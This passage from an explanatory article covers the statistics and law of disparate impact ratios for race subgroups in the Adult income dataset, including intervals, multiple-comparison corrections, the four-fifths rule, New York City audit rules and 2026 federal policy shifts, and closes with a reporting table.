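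Subtracting the sampling variance only reduces the standard deviation of the positive rates across the five race categories in the training labels from 8.3 points to 8.2. The racial gap in Adult is therefore far too large to be an artefact of small groups, although the rate of any one small category remains uncertain.

### Subgroups with no positives

If nobody in a subgroup has the favourable label, its ratio to any subgroup with positives is 0, so it is part of the worst pair, however small the subgroup is. The interval is also undefined, because its formula divides by the number of positives.

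An upper limit for the subgroup's true rate is more informative. If there are no positives among n people, the highest true rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this limit is about 3/n. If none of the 271 people in Other were high earners, the limit would be 1.1%, or 0.04 times the White rate, which would be strong evidence of a disparity. For a subgroup of 20 people with no high earners, the limit is 13.9%, or 0.54 times the White rate. For a subgroup of ten, it is 25.9%, slightly above the White rate, so the subgroup's true rate could equal that of White people even though its observed ratio is zero, the lowest possible.

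A common workaround is to add 0.5 to the numbers of positives and negatives. For the subgroup of ten, this gives a ratio to White of 0.18 and an interval from 0.01 to 2.7. The interval shows that ten people provide almost no information, but the 0.18 comes entirely from the added half and should not be reported alone. If neither subgroup has any positives, the ratio is 0 / 0, and reporting only the counts is best.

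### Testing ten pairs at once

If two subgroups have the same true rate, the 95% interval for their disparate impact ratio has about a 5% chance of excluding 1, which is a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm increases with the number of pairs. For five equally large subgroups with the same true rate, that chance is about 29% across the ten pairs.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error rate by the number of comparisons. With ten pairs, each interval becomes a 99.5% interval, so 2.81 replaces 1.96 in the formula. The interval for Other and White widens from 0.25–0.52 to 0.21–0.62. The intervals for the six pairs that cross the two tiers in Adult all remain below 0.8.

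One can also begin by testing all the subgroups together with the chi-square test, which Žliobaitė lists for this purpose. It adds up how far each subgroup's counts are from those expected if every rate equalled the overall rate. For the five race categories, the result is 331, compared with a threshold of 9.5, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the differences in rates. For Black, Amer-Indian-Eskimo and Other alone, the result is 2.4, below the threshold of 6.0, so the data don't show that these three rates differ. They may still differ, since two of the categories are so small that the test can detect only large differences.

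A correction for ten pairs also applies when someone looks at all ten ratios and publishes only one, because they have still made ten comparisons. In Adult, a company that wanted to appear fair could report White against Asian-Pac-Islander (0.96), and a critic could report Other against Asian-Pac-Islander (0.35). Selection can also happen unintentionally, for example when software compares Black with White by default. Choosing the pairs before looking at the data prevents both kinds of selection. If it is too late for that, publishing the whole matrix lets readers make their own comparisons.

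### Legal practice

The disparate impact ratio comes from employment law. Besse and colleagues trace the four-fifths rule to a California agency in 1971. The federal government adopted it in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, which use the highest selection rate as the ratio's denominator.

The guidelines allow exceptions to the 0.8 threshold. A lower ratio may not count as adverse impact if it involves small numbers and the difference is not statistically significant, while a higher ratio may still count if the difference is both statistically and practically significant. The guidelines call for regular checks only on groups that make up at least 2% of the employer's workforce or the local labour force.

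New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools and began enforcing this in July 2023. The audits also use the highest rate as the denominator. According to Wang, the rule allows auditors to leave a category out of the calculations if it makes up less than 2% of the data. An auditor who does this must still give a reason and publish the category's size and selection rate.

In the Adult training file, the exemption would apply to Amer-Indian-Eskimo (1.0% of records) and Other (0.8%), the two categories with the lowest rates. Excluding them raises the lowest ratio from 0.35 to 0.47. The city also requires ratios for combinations of race and sex. Five of the ten race-sex cells in Adult each hold less than 2% of records, including all four for Amer-Indian-Eskimo and Other. Excluding these five cells changes the lowest ratio less, from 0.16 (women in Other compared with Asian-Pac-Islander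 men) to 0.17 (Black women compared with the same men).

The 2% limit is a crude substitute for a confidence interval. It excludes a category with 1% of a million applicants, even though 10,000 people give a very stable rate, but includes a category with 5% of 200 applicants, which is only ten people. A minimum number of people or a maximum interval width would work better.

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces employment discrimination law. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, reports that on June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone. In the office's view, liability should cover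 only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and plaintiffs should have to prove that the practice, rather than an outside factor, caused the disparity.

By October 2026, the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. A proposal under review doesn't withdraw the guidelines. An opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel guides federal agencies but doesn't bind the courts. New York's audit requirement is a city law, separate from the federal guidelines.

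Someone reporting on a classifier can now use the four-fifths rule more safely to describe disparities than to predict what federal agencies will do. The legal opinion also contains the objection that the guidelines push employers towards race-based decisions. An employer who reweighed training data by race to improve its ratios might face the same objection.

### A reporting table for Adult

The table below reports the income labels in the training file. The main reference is Asian-Pac-Islander, which has the highest rate. The last column adds White as a second reference because its rate is the most stable. The intervals in parentheses are corrected for ten pairs, so they remain valid even though the choice of main reference depended on the data.

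| Race category | High earners | Records | Positive rate | Ratio to Asian-Pac-Islander | Ratio to White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian-Pac-Islander | 276 | 1,039 | 26.6% | 1 | 1.04 (0.90–1.20) |
| White | 7,117 | 27,816 | 25.6% | 0.96 (0.83–1.12) | 1 |
| Black | 387 | 3,124 | 12.4% | 0.47 (0.38–0.57) | 0.48 (0.42–0.56) |
| Amer-Indian-Eskimo | 36 | 311 | 11.6% | 0.44 (0.27–0.69) | 0.45 (0.29–0.70) |
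| Other | 25 | 271 | 9.2% | 0.35 (0.20–0.60) | 0.36 (0.21–0.62) |

The worst pair is Other and Asian-Pac-Islander, with a ratio of 0.35 and a gap of 17.3 percentage points. Other has the lowest observed rate, but the data can't show that its true rate is lower than that of Black or Amer-Indian-Eskimo people. The table includes all five categories, and readers can use the counts to calculate any ratio or interval that it leaves out.

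To evaluate reweighing, one would make the same table for predictions on unweighted test data from a classifier trained with the weights and from one trained without them. This comparison needs a large test set. With only 72 people in Other, as in the test data used by Moturu and colleagues, an observed ratio of 0.36 relative to White would have a corrected interval from about 0.13 to 1.02, so even a disparity as large as the one in the Adult labels would be hard to distinguish from parity.
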